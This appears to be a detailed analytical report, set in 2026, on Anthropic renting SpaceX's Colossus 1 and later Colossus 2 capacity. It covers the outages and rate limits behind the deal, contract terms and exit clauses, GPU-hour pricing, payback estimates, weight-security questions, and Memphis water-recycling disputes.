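A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a developer conference that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen "80x growth per year in revenue and usage" in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The 80x figure is an annual rate. Anthropic's revenue had roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would make it 81 times as large. Tenfold annual growth would have meant an increase of about 80% in the quarter. If usage rose in step with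 revenue, Anthropic entered April with about 70% more demand than it had planned for. Amodei said he hoped the pace would not continue because it was "too hard to handle", according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

Customers experienced the strain as outages. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reported that Claude's API, which lets other companies' software use the models, was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, which amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Ji put the availability of Anthropic's core services at about 99.1%, or almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with five minutes at the industry's "gold standard" of 99.999%.

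The measurement company Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its usual number of user complaints. Four major AI apps had 51 such days in the first quarter, and Claude had 39 of them, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. A service gaining users quickly gets more complaints, so this count may exaggerate how much less reliable Claude was than its rivals.

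Anthropic also rationed use. Claude's subscribers have one allowance for each five-hour period and another for each week. From 13 to 28 March, Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance outside the weekday peak of 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*. On 26 March, it also made the five-hour allowance run out faster during the peak. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* reported that an Anthropic engineer expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Both measures shifted work to quieter hours, so Anthropic apparently still had chips to spare at those times.

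Not all the complaints came from a lack of chips. Many developers thought Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had traced the problem to three of its own engineering mistakes. But when Anthropic announced a larger deal with Amazon in April, it acknowledged that growth had hurt reliability and performance, especially at peak hours. Some customers took work elsewhere. ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, had moved one of its projects to Codex, OpenAI's rival product, after repeated service errors (*Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity*).

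### The announcement of 6 May

Ami Vora, Anthropic's head of product, announced the SpaceX deal on stage at the conference in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic said in writing that it had signed an agreement to use "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, which would give it access to more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month". The owner's announcement, SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), gave the same number of GPUs but no date.

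The main attraction of Colossus 1 was how soon Anthropic could use it, because the chips were already installed, powered and cooled. Anthropic listed its other large deals in the same announcement. Amazon was due to supply nearly a gigawatt, about three times the capacity of Colossus 1, but over the rest of the year. A 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom would not deliver anything until 2027.

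Neither company's formal announcement mentioned Colossus 2, although Anthropic's agreements also covered capacity there, as SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison, showed two weeks later.

Anthropic also "expressed interest" in developing several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit with SpaceX. SpaceX had recently asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch a million satellites for an orbital data center, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude Code rate limits after deal with SpaceX*.

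### How limits could rise before the new chips were in use

Anthropic relaxed its limits the same day, announcing three changes. MindStudio's *Claude Code Rate Limits Just Doubled* gave the API figures for lowest-tier customers.

| Service | Change on 6 May | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Twice the five-hour allowance | Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise subscribers |
| Claude Code | No reduction at peak hours | Pro and Max subscribers |
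| API for Claude Opus models | Higher limits, for example 500,000 input tokens a minute instead of 30,000 in the lowest tier | Developers who pay for the API |

Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026) and many other reports linked these changes to Colossus 1. But Anthropic had promised the new chips only within the month, so it must have handled the extra usage some other way at first.

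A usage limit caps what one customer can use without reserving any hardware, and most customers stay well below it. Doubling the limit therefore increases total use by much less than double. Anthropic also did not list any change to the weekly allowances, so a subscriber who regularly used up the weekly allowance could now work faster but might not get any more done over the week.

Anthropic was also getting chips from other suppliers. In April it had said a significant number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips would come online in the second quarter, and on 6 May it credited the higher limits to the SpaceX agreement "along with our other recent compute deals". Because a whole data center was due within weeks, it could also run its existing machines closer to capacity for a short time.

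There is no public evidence that Anthropic used any of Colossus 1 before it announced the deal, though it could have. More likely, Anthropic relied on the Amazon chips for the first weeks while expecting more capacity, and Colossus 1 then let it keep the higher limits as demand continued to grow.

### What Anthropic received and when

SpaceXAI described the deal as an agreement "to provide access". Anthropic can use the computers, while SpaceX kept the chips and the building and continued to operate the site. Under such a contract, SpaceX would normally still replace failed GPUs and keep the cooling and power running. The companies have not said whether Anthropic controls the machines directly or works through software that SpaceX manages.

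Anthropic said the capacity would directly benefit Pro and Max subscribers, and Ars Technica reported that Amodei told the conference the same. That means inference, which is also the use given in the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). Neither company said the contract rules out training, and SpaceXAI advertised the cluster for both training and inference. Even if the Memphis chips are used only for inference, the deal can help Anthropic train models, because moving subscribers' requests to Memphis frees chips elsewhere.

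It is uncertain exactly when Anthropic began using the data center. Epoch AI chose 1 June based on the promise in the announcement, not an observed change. Satellite images can show cooling towers, but not whose model the chips are running.

SpaceX's prospectus is better evidence, and it says that capacity would be "ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee", so Anthropic did not get all the capacity at once. But this schedule covers both Colossus sites, so Anthropic could have received all of Colossus 1 in May and the capacity at Colossus 2 in June.

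xAI also retired several older models at about the same time. On the night before the announcement, it told customers that eight models would stop working on 15 May, including Grok 3 and the original Grok 4, both of which it had trained at Colossus 1. Willison wondered whether xAI had been running them there. If it had, the shutdown would put the handover of at least some machines in mid-May. But Musk had said in July 2025 that outside cloud providers were handling xAI's inference, so the retirement may have had nothing to do with the building. Anthropic probably began with part of the site in May and had all of it at some point in June.

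### Moving Claude onto the machines

Anthropic could plan to fill a data center of this size within weeks because it already ran Claude on Nvidia GPUs, as well as Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Much of a model's speed depends on small programs called kernels, which engineers write for a particular type of chip. A developer whose software ran only on TPUs would have had to write and test new kernels before it could make good use of Colossus 1. Anthropic already had kernels for Nvidia hardware, though it may have needed to tune them for the mix of H100s, H200s and GB200s in Memphis.

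Before a new user can take over a cluster, the previous one has to stop its jobs and remove its data, including any copies of its models. Engineers then install or check the system software, including the GPU drivers and the program that assigns work to each machine. They also test the hardware, because a cluster with 230,000 GPUs almost always has some faulty ones. Then they load the inference software and compare its output with that of other sites, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and a small software error can make a model worse without crashing it.

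Copying a model is the quick part of the handover. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry that to Memphis in about 80 seconds, and the network inside the building could then distribute it.

Fitting the model into three kinds of machine is harder. A server with eight H100s has about 0.65 terabytes of GPU memory, so each copy of this trillion-parameter model would need two servers. One copy would just fit on a single H200 server, but would leave little memory for conversations in progress. A GB200 rack, with about 13 terabytes, could hold a dozen copies. Operators therefore have to decide which models and customers to assign to each type of machine.

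An inference site also needs a different connection to the outside world, because it has to receive requests from millions of people, whereas most training traffic stays inside the cluster. The provider's systems have to check each customer's account and choose a site with free chips. Sending follow-up messages to the same site helps because its chips may still have the results of processing the earlier conversation.

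Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI who had worked on its computing power and left about a month earlier, said on the day of the announcement that he was joining Anthropic's compute team, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic signs computing deal with SpaceX to meet AI demand*. It isn't known whether he worked on the move to Memphis.

Leaving quickly would be much harder for Anthropic than moving in, because it would need somewhere else to run the same work. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity, changes to software pipelines and the cost of slower responses.

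### Protecting the weights in a rival's building

Anyone who copied Claude's weights could run the model without Anthropic and retrain it to remove its safeguards. At Colossus 1, Anthropic has to put those weights on machines that a competitor owns and maintains.

Ordinary encryption can protect the weights on their way to Memphis and in storage, but the chips need them decrypted to calculate an answer. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have an optional mode, called confidential computing, that blocks the machine's operator from reading the GPU's memory through ordinary software. It also lets the customer check that a machine is running approved software before sending it the key to decrypt the weights. This is a good defense against a curious administrator but a weaker one against a determined owner, who can open the servers and attach equipment, taking as long as necessary.

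In its announcement, Anthropic said in general terms that it adds capacity in countries where the supply chain for hardware, networking and facilities will be secure. Neither company explained how Anthropic would protect its model weights at Colossus 1. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic uses confidential computing in Memphis, who holds the administrator accounts, whether Anthropic's own staff control access to the halls, or which models it runs there. Anthropic could limit the damage from a theft by keeping its most capable models at other sites, but it has not said that it does. Companies often have good reason to keep such details secret, so not disclosing them is not evidence of weak protection.

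Anthropic already faced a version of this risk with its other suppliers. Google rents it chips and develops Gemini, which competes directly with Claude. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and would lose money if someone stole its models. The May announcements describe no similar stake for SpaceX. But SpaceX wants to rent computers to other AI companies, and few would trust it after a theft. That makes deliberate theft by the company unlikely, though it might not stop a single employee or an outside hacker.

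As the operator, SpaceX has to supply the electricity, so it can presumably see how hard the chips are working at each hour of the day. That would give it a rough idea of a competitor's demand, even without access to the model weights.

### Musk's change of mind

Musk had been attacking Anthropic for months. When Anthropic cut off xAI's access to Claude in January 2026, he replied that Anthropic had "done something special with coding" but that the cutoff was "not good for their karma". On 12 February, when Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round, he accused its models of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. The Decoder noted that he gave no evidence.

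On 6 May Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they ensured that Claude was "good for humanity", and that he was impressed. "No one set off my evil detector," he added. He expected Claude to be good "so long as they engage in critical self-examination". He did not say that Anthropic had fixed the bias he complained about in February, or that he had been wrong about it.

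By his account, he approved the agreement only days before the announcement. The companies had probably been talking for longer, since an agreement of this size takes time to negotiate. ServeTheHome wrote that Anthropic had approached SpaceX but did not give a date.

Analysts mostly looked for other motives. SpaceX had filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 April. The analysts quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, thought the deal had more to do with the coming prospectus than with Anthropic. Musk was also suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. The technology researcher Ben Pouladian wrote in a post quoted by Axios, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner." The two motives are compatible, but the financial one explains more. Musk was already in conflict with OpenAI in February, when he was still calling Anthropic evil, but the share sale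 was now only weeks away.

Musk compared the arrangement to SpaceX's rocket business, which launches satellites for competitors "with fair terms and pricing". But a launch customer controls its own satellite after the launch, while Anthropic depends on SpaceX's machines every day.

Musk also made the deal conditional on Anthropic's AI not harming humanity, but he did not define harm or say who would judge it. Roytburg pointed out that the condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, and told her that the main uncertainty was Musk, who "can change his mind". SpaceX may not need the condition to withdraw, because either party can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

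## May to December 2026: price, contract terms and the right to leave

Anthropic and SpaceX announced the Colossus 1 deal on 6 May without a price. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figure, according to *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026). By late October, the companies had agreed on about $3.1 billion a month for much more capacity and postponed the date from which either could leave. They have not published the contracts, so outsiders know the terms only from each company's summaries for its investors.

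### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

SpaceX described the terms in its prospectus of 20 May and again in the final version of 12 June. The later figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale. On 29 September, Reuters reported on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, and *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光* (龙) recounted the report for Chinese readers. Anthropic made the prospectus public on 26 October, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared it with SpaceX's version in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter on company filings.

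| Terms as of | Monthly fee | Most that Anthropic could pay | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | 90 days' notice |
| 12 June | $1.25 billion | About $45 billion | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| 29 September | Not reported | $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice for most of the total |
| 26 October | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers everything | $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

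The June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, had announced the extension to Colossus 2 in a post. Anthropic had already rented all of Colossus 1 in May, so the capacity it added between June and October must be outside Colossus 1.

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver the last of it in December, but some had arrived well before then. SpaceX received $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a client it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. That averages about $1.68 billion a month, a third more than the June fee.

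The October total also suggests a later end date. Anthropic wrote only that the terms extend "into 2029". If all of Customer B's payments came from Anthropic, and Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, it would reach $120.5 billion between October and early December 2029, rather than in May. Alternatively, the agreements could still end in May if Anthropic set the ceiling higher than it expects to pay.

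### Musk's "180-day lease"

On 28 May, while SpaceX was seeking investors, Musk wrote on X that the company had not committed to leasing out Colossus for years. He called the deal a "180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026) quoted this description and concluded that he had contradicted the prospectus.

Musk had contradicted the prospectus less than it seemed. The prospectus set a fee through May 2029 but let either side cancel, so the three years were never binding. The final version added a three-month minimum. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, which is probably what Musk meant. Cape Fear Advisors gives 3 May as the signing date. Under the June terms, either side could have given notice from early August and ended the deal around 1 November, 182 days after signing. Taken literally, Musk's wording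 would put the notice period after the 180 days, making late January 2027 the earliest possible end.

Under the June terms, Anthropic was committed to paying SpaceX for two months at a reduced fee and about four at the full fee. The total is between $5 billion and $7.5 billion, at most a sixth of the $45 billion reported in headlines. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, put the commitment at $3.8 billion, but it assumed that Anthropic could give notice from the day of signing, which the final prospectus rules out.

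In early June, Musk wrote that the deal might end or might continue at a lower, equal or higher price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him promising a "reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needed the chips back. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has said that the contracts require an off-ramp.

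The October terms moved the first possible notice from August 2026 to January 2027. Anthropic gave only the months in which the initial periods end, so the earliest end dates are ranges. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, the first agreement would end between early April and early May 2027, and the second between the end of May and the end of June. Neither company has said which agreement covers Colossus 1.

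The binding commitment is larger than it was in June but still a small share of the $120.5 billion total. Both agreements must run from December until the end of March, a period worth about $12.4 billion, or 10% of the total. If both lasted through June 2027, SpaceX would receive $21.7 billion, or 18%.

### What SpaceX told the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, requires companies to publish certain important contracts. Contracts signed in the ordinary course of business are exempt unless the company is "substantially dependent" on them. On 29 May, the day after Musk's post, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing its agreement with Anthropic.

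SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that the agreements were ordinary business and that SpaceX did not depend on them. If Anthropic left, they said, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because chips for advanced AI were scarce, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also argued that a contract either side could end on 90 days' notice was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

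Investors could not weigh that argument before they bought. SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June, but the SEC did not release the letters until 13 July (Usvyatsky and McKenna 2026, *Post-mortem*).

The claim about other customers was reasonable in June 2026. Google had agreed to rent SpaceX chips within days of the letter, at a higher price per GPU than Anthropic's. The claim about SpaceX's own models was weaker for Colossus 1, because Bloomberg's sources described trouble connecting it to the newer campuses.

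Both claims depend on the shortage, however. Anthropic is most likely to leave when it can get chips more cheaply elsewhere, and other customers could then do the same. SpaceX would be looking for a new tenant just as rents were falling. The notice clause makes it easier for Anthropic to leave, but SpaceX would still depend on the income, and few other companies could take over a contract of this size.

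SpaceX's position has since become harder to defend, because the agreements now have longer minimum terms and one customer supplied more than a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since the final prospectus. In August it told investors that its cloud contracts generally allow termination on 90 days' notice after "a number of months", which would fit either the June terms or the longer ones.

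### Why each side might want a short exit

"The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," Musk wrote on 28 May, explaining that SpaceX might need the computers back. SpaceX gave the same reason in its prospectus, writing that the structure let it earn money from unused capacity while keeping the option of "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives". There is no published account of the negotiations from Anthropic's side. The short term also gave SpaceX half of its case for keeping the contracts private.

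The option to raise the price may be worth more to SpaceX than the option to train Grok. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久* (2026) reported that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted SpaceX might give Anthropic notice and resell the capacity at two to three times the price if computing power stays this scarce. Even if SpaceX never cancels, its right to do so gives it a strong position in a renegotiation.

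Anthropic has its own reasons to want the right to leave. A three-year commitment in Memphis would have left it paying for old Hopper chips after better ones became available. It also wrote in its prospectus that short-term capacity costs more and that it plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity. Some of that will come from Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the chips inside. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

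Under the same clause, Anthropic could lose hundreds of thousands of GPUs in three months. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built over several years to distribute work among different chips and cloud companies, which should make a move easier. But the software can only send work to chips that Anthropic has. PitchBook's estimate of $3 billion to $5 billion for an emergency move was based on the smaller May contract.

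That risk probably explains why both sides accepted a longer minimum term by October. Anthropic got protection against a sudden recall through the winter, and SpaceX got more certain income while it paid for new chips.

### The price of a GPU-hour

Dividing $1.25 billion by 325,000 GPUs gives about $3,850 per GPU each month. A month has about 730 hours, so the June price was about $5.27 per GPU-hour.

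This assumes that SpaceX had delivered all the chips, charged the full fee and kept every chip available around the clock. It also spreads the fee evenly over old and new chips. Anthropic pays for access whether or not it uses the chips, so if it kept them busy 70% of the time, each hour of use per chip would cost about $7.50.

The price looks high next to the $2 per H100-hour that Epoch AI considered typical when it estimated the cost of training Grok 4. Newer chips account for part of the gap. If the roughly 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 are as fast as B200s, the whole package is equivalent to about 516,000 H100s, and the price is $3.32 per H100-equivalent hour, still two thirds above $2. Anthropic was renting in a tighter market, for a short term and at a few weeks' notice, all of which would raise the price.

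Google pays about $11.46 per GPU-hour, based on the $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026). That is more than twice Anthropic's June price, as Palihapitiya's prediction would require. But if Google's chips are all Blackwells, the difference shrinks to a little over a third after adjusting for speed. Since most of the chips at Colossus 1 are Hoppers, SpaceX is unlikely to be able to double its rent there.

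Anthropic did not disclose how many GPUs the October terms cover, so the calculation cannot be repeated for them. The additional $1.85 billion a month would pay for about 480,000 more GPUs at the June price, or about 220,000 at Google's price.

### How long Colossus 1 takes to earn back its cost

SpaceX has not said how much of the fee is for Colossus 1. If the fee is proportional to the number of GPUs, the site's 220,000 GPUs bring in about $850 million a month. Epoch AI estimates that the site cost $12.9 billion to build, so the rent would cover that in roughly 15 months, before running costs. Other ways of dividing the June fee give slightly longer periods.

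| Basis for dividing the fee | Colossus 1's share | Rent per month | Months to reach $12.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, using Anthropic's minimum of 220,000 | 68% | $850 million | 15 |
| GPUs, using Epoch AI's count of 230,000 | 71% | $880 million | 15 |
| IT power | 63% | $790 million | 16 |
| H100-equivalents | 53% | $670 million | 19 |

The last two rows assume that the chips at Colossus 2 are as fast as B200s and need as much power. Counting in H100-equivalents probably understates the older chips' value for inference, so the true figure may be between the rows' figures.

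The construction cost is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the power estimate behind it were off by a factor of 1.4, the 15 months could be as few as 11 or as many as 21. Epoch AI's general rule of $38 million per megawatt could also be wrong for xAI.

Electricity hardly changes the result. If the whole site draws 250 to 410 megawatts on average and power costs an illustrative $70 per megawatt-hour, the bill is $13 million to $21 million a month, no more than 2.5% of the rent. Interest could cost more, since each percentage point on $12.9 billion adds about $11 million a month. Staff, repairs and replacement chips would add further costs.

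Anthropic is not obliged to stay for 15 months at the full fee. Full payments were due to begin in July 2026, so 15 months of them would run through September 2027. If the agreement for Colossus 1 ended at the earliest possible date, in April 2027, SpaceX would have collected about nine full months of rent, or $7.7 billion, plus some payment for May and June 2026. The $7.7 billion is around 60% of the building cost. To recover the rest, SpaceX would need Anthropic to stay or another tenant to replace it.

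The cost of construction was irrelevant to SpaceX's decision in May, though, because xAI had already spent the money. SpaceX had to compare the rent with what else the chips could earn. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, which is less than one month of Anthropic's fee. The payback period is more useful to a company considering building such a site to rent out, and that company would have to expect today's prices to last.

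### The claim of payback in under a month

Before SpaceX's share sale, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reported that an early draft of the prospectus had put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, a number SpaceX removed from later versions. Morningstar combined that number with the $1.25 billion monthly fee and concluded that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in under a month, or in 2.2 months if the real cost was twice as high. The two results are slightly inconsistent, because 2.2 months at twice the cost implies 1.1 months at the original cost.

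The larger problem is that $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.07 kilowatts per B200, one megawatt can run about 480 B200s. If $2.7 million covered everything, each GPU would cost about $5,600, including its share of the building, cooling and network. Anthropic pays that much rent per GPU in six weeks, and it would have had little reason to rent chips so cheap to buy.

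SpaceX's own accounts support the same conclusion. It reported $20.4 billion of capital spending on AI from January 2025 to March 2026. At $2.7 million per megawatt, that would have paid for about 7,600 megawatts. But SpaceX reported about 1,000 megawatts at both sites together, and xAI had paid for some of that in 2024.

Morningstar also called the cost a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark, which would put the benchmark at about $11 million per megawatt. Under Epoch AI's rule of $38 million per megawatt, a third, or almost $13 million, goes to everything except servers and networking. So the benchmark appears to cover only buildings, power and cooling. SpaceX may well have built those parts cheaply, but the chips cost far more.

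With chips included, the capacity in the June agreement would cost about $20 billion by Epoch AI's rule, and the payback period would be 16 months instead of one. That would still be quick for a data center, but slow enough for the right to leave on 90 days' notice to matter. With a one-month payback, SpaceX would recover its money before the notice period ended.

### What short-term capacity costs Anthropic

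Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its first in any quarter covered by its prospectus, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, although revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found the explanation for the loss in the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November.

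Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% to $9.9 billion. The company spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before. About half of the total, $5.0 billion, was for capacity under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named this and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the main reasons for the loss.

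Anthropic did not say who supplied the short-term capacity. The amount is almost identical to the $5.03 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B in the same quarter, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of it. The match could still be partly a coincidence, since the two companies may record the same payments differently.

Anthropic also did not say how large the extra cost was. A 12% discount on its short-term capacity would have been enough to turn the loss into a small profit, and with a discount of a third it would have made about $1.1 billion. Even at the higher price, the capacity may have been worth having, because without it Anthropic would have had to turn customers away or restore the usage limits it had lifted in May, and could have lost customers to OpenAI.

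Anthropic's computing costs are about to rise. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX alone will cost it $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all computing in the third quarter. Anthropic can afford that for a while, since it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but its revenue would have to keep growing quickly for its margins to recover.

### SpaceX's largest customer

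Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). SpaceX had disclosed that Customer B supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, up from 19.5% in the second quarter. The AI unit made its first profit in the third quarter. The next-largest customer, which may be several government agencies counted together, supplied 16.6%, according to *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光* (杨).

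The identification comes from one unnamed person, but it is consistent with the size of the payment. Few other companies could have paid SpaceX $5 billion in a quarter, and that amount is between what Anthropic would have owed at the June fee and at the October fee.

Anthropic and Google together supplied less than 45% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Only Anthropic and the government group each passed 10%, so Google must have supplied less than that. Udinmwen's report in late November that SpaceX was making more than half its money by renting computers to the two AI companies was therefore not true of that quarter, but it may become true in the months after December. At full rates they would pay about $12.1 billion a quarter, which would be at least 56% of SpaceX's revenue if the rest of its business stayed the same size. Anthropic alone would supply 43% or slightly more.

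SpaceX would survive Anthropic's departure, because Starlink and the launch business have their own customers. Musk has made this point, arguing that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that depend only on AI data centers. But SpaceX is buying chips as if demand will keep growing. 钛媒体's *Anthropic要跑？* cited an estimate by the bank Nomura that SpaceX has been Nvidia's largest customer since mid-2026 and could take 20 to 40% of Nvidia's NVL72 racks in 2027. SpaceX would have to pay for those racks even if Anthropic left.

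### Talk of leaving, and of staying

According to reports in November, Anthropic executives had told analysts that the contracts would not continue past the middle of 2027. Under the terms disclosed in October, that would require giving notice on both agreements almost as soon as possible. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but that the opposite was more likely.

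A week later, Musk said Anthropic had indicated that it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to the Serbian news story *Musk* (2026). That is about 30 times the IT power of Colossus 1 and about six times the 1.7 gigawatts that 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports SpaceX had installed by the end of September.

Both accounts are secondhand, and both companies had something to gain. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had told investors that it would replace expensive capacity with cheaper capacity. SpaceX's investors had just learned how much of its revenue depended on one customer. Both accounts could be right if Anthropic let the existing agreements end and signed a longer, cheaper one for newer chips.

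Whether Anthropic gives up any chips may depend on its other suppliers. AMD, a rival of Nvidia, has agreed to provide a first gigawatt in the first half of 2027, but TeraWulf, another of Anthropic's landlords, will not begin to deliver its 401 megawatts until late that year. Many of the larger projects depend on financing, buildings or permits that the suppliers do not yet have. If those projects are late, Anthropic will find it hard to give up any chips by June, whatever the chips cost.

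Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would give up SpaceX's capacity first, because it appears to be the most expensive and is the only capacity that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Colossus 1 has the oldest chips in that capacity, but they could still be worth keeping if SpaceX lowered the rent.

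## May to December 2026: what the new tenant changed for Memphis

SpaceX has continued to run Colossus 1 since Anthropic arrived. It kept the turbines, the cooling towers and the utility accounts, and it remained responsible for its promises to the city. In May 2026 residents were most concerned about the promised plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, because SpaceX had stopped building it a month earlier.

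### Why the city wanted a water recycling plant

Colossus 1 cools itself by evaporating drinking water, which Memphis gets entirely from the Memphis Sand Aquifer. A thick layer of clay separates the aquifer from polluted groundwater nearer the surface. A 2023 study cited in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) found six breaches in the clay and 36 suspected ones. Pumping near a breach can draw the shallow water down through it. Residents worry most about arsenic from the coal ash ponds of a closed TVA power plant near the data center. TVA says its ash has not affected the aquifer. Daniel Larsen, an earth scientist at the University of Memphis, says researchers lack current independent data for the area.

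The idea of a wastewater recycling plant is older than xAI. In 2016 TVA planned to drill wells near the ash ponds to cool a new gas plant, and residents founded a group called Protect Our Aquifer to fight the plan. TVA dropped it in 2019. MLGW was already designing a facility to clean wastewater for industry when xAI came to Memphis, but had not found the money, so city officials asked xAI to build it. Sarah Houston, who runs Protect Our Aquifer, says the officials also warned the company that residents would oppose a private well. xAI agreed to buy drinking water from MLGW until the recycling plant opened, which it expected in the fall of 2026.

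The recycling plant would take treated wastewater from a nearby municipal treatment plant and could also supply other industrial users, such as TVA. Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027* reports the recycling plant's planned capacity, which is far more than the data center needs.

| Quantity | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| MLGW's 2024 forecast for Colossus 1 at full size | 1 million |
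| xAI's purchases from MLGW, March 2026 | 812,502 |
| xAI's request for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | Up to 3.7 million |
| Planned capacity of the recycling plant | Up to 13 million |

The March figure of 812,502 gallons a day, which the Memphis Flyer took from Protect Our Aquifer, comes from the last months of xAI's own use of the building and may be a poor guide to Anthropic's. Evaporating that much water removes heat at an average rate of about 86 megawatts, a quarter of the site's 340 megawatts of IT power. Cooling towers lose some heat directly to cool spring air, and the chips may not have been heavily used. If all the chips ran at full power on hot days and evaporation did all the cooling, the site would need more than 3 million gallons a day. A tenant that uses the chips more heavily will use more water, though probably much less than that maximum on most days.

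### From groundbreaking to a new start date

The City Council delayed a vote on selling xAI 13 acres for the water plant in early 2025, according to The Daily Memphian's *Proposed xAI water plant is the ‘right thing to do’*. xAI broke ground that October and got more construction permits in early March 2026, then halted work in April. Its project manager, Mark Carroll, told The Daily Memphian that the pause had surprised him and that a warehouse of custom-built equipment was waiting to be installed. Musk wrote the next day that the company needed to finish Colossus 2 first.

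Money may have played a part. MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told council members that the projected cost had risen from $80 million to around $200 million, the Memphis Flyer reported. But he told a television station that MLGW had given xAI the $200 million estimate in their first conversation, and that xAI had been optimistic about doing the project for $80 million. By that account, xAI's estimate had risen to match the utility's. Gaffney reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June share sale, so it could afford either sum.

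In 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*, a blogger from Memphis wondered whether the company had paused the recycling plant because it wanted to leave Colossus 1. That is unlikely, because SpaceX then bought both the data center building and, for $820,000, the plant's 13-acre site in May.

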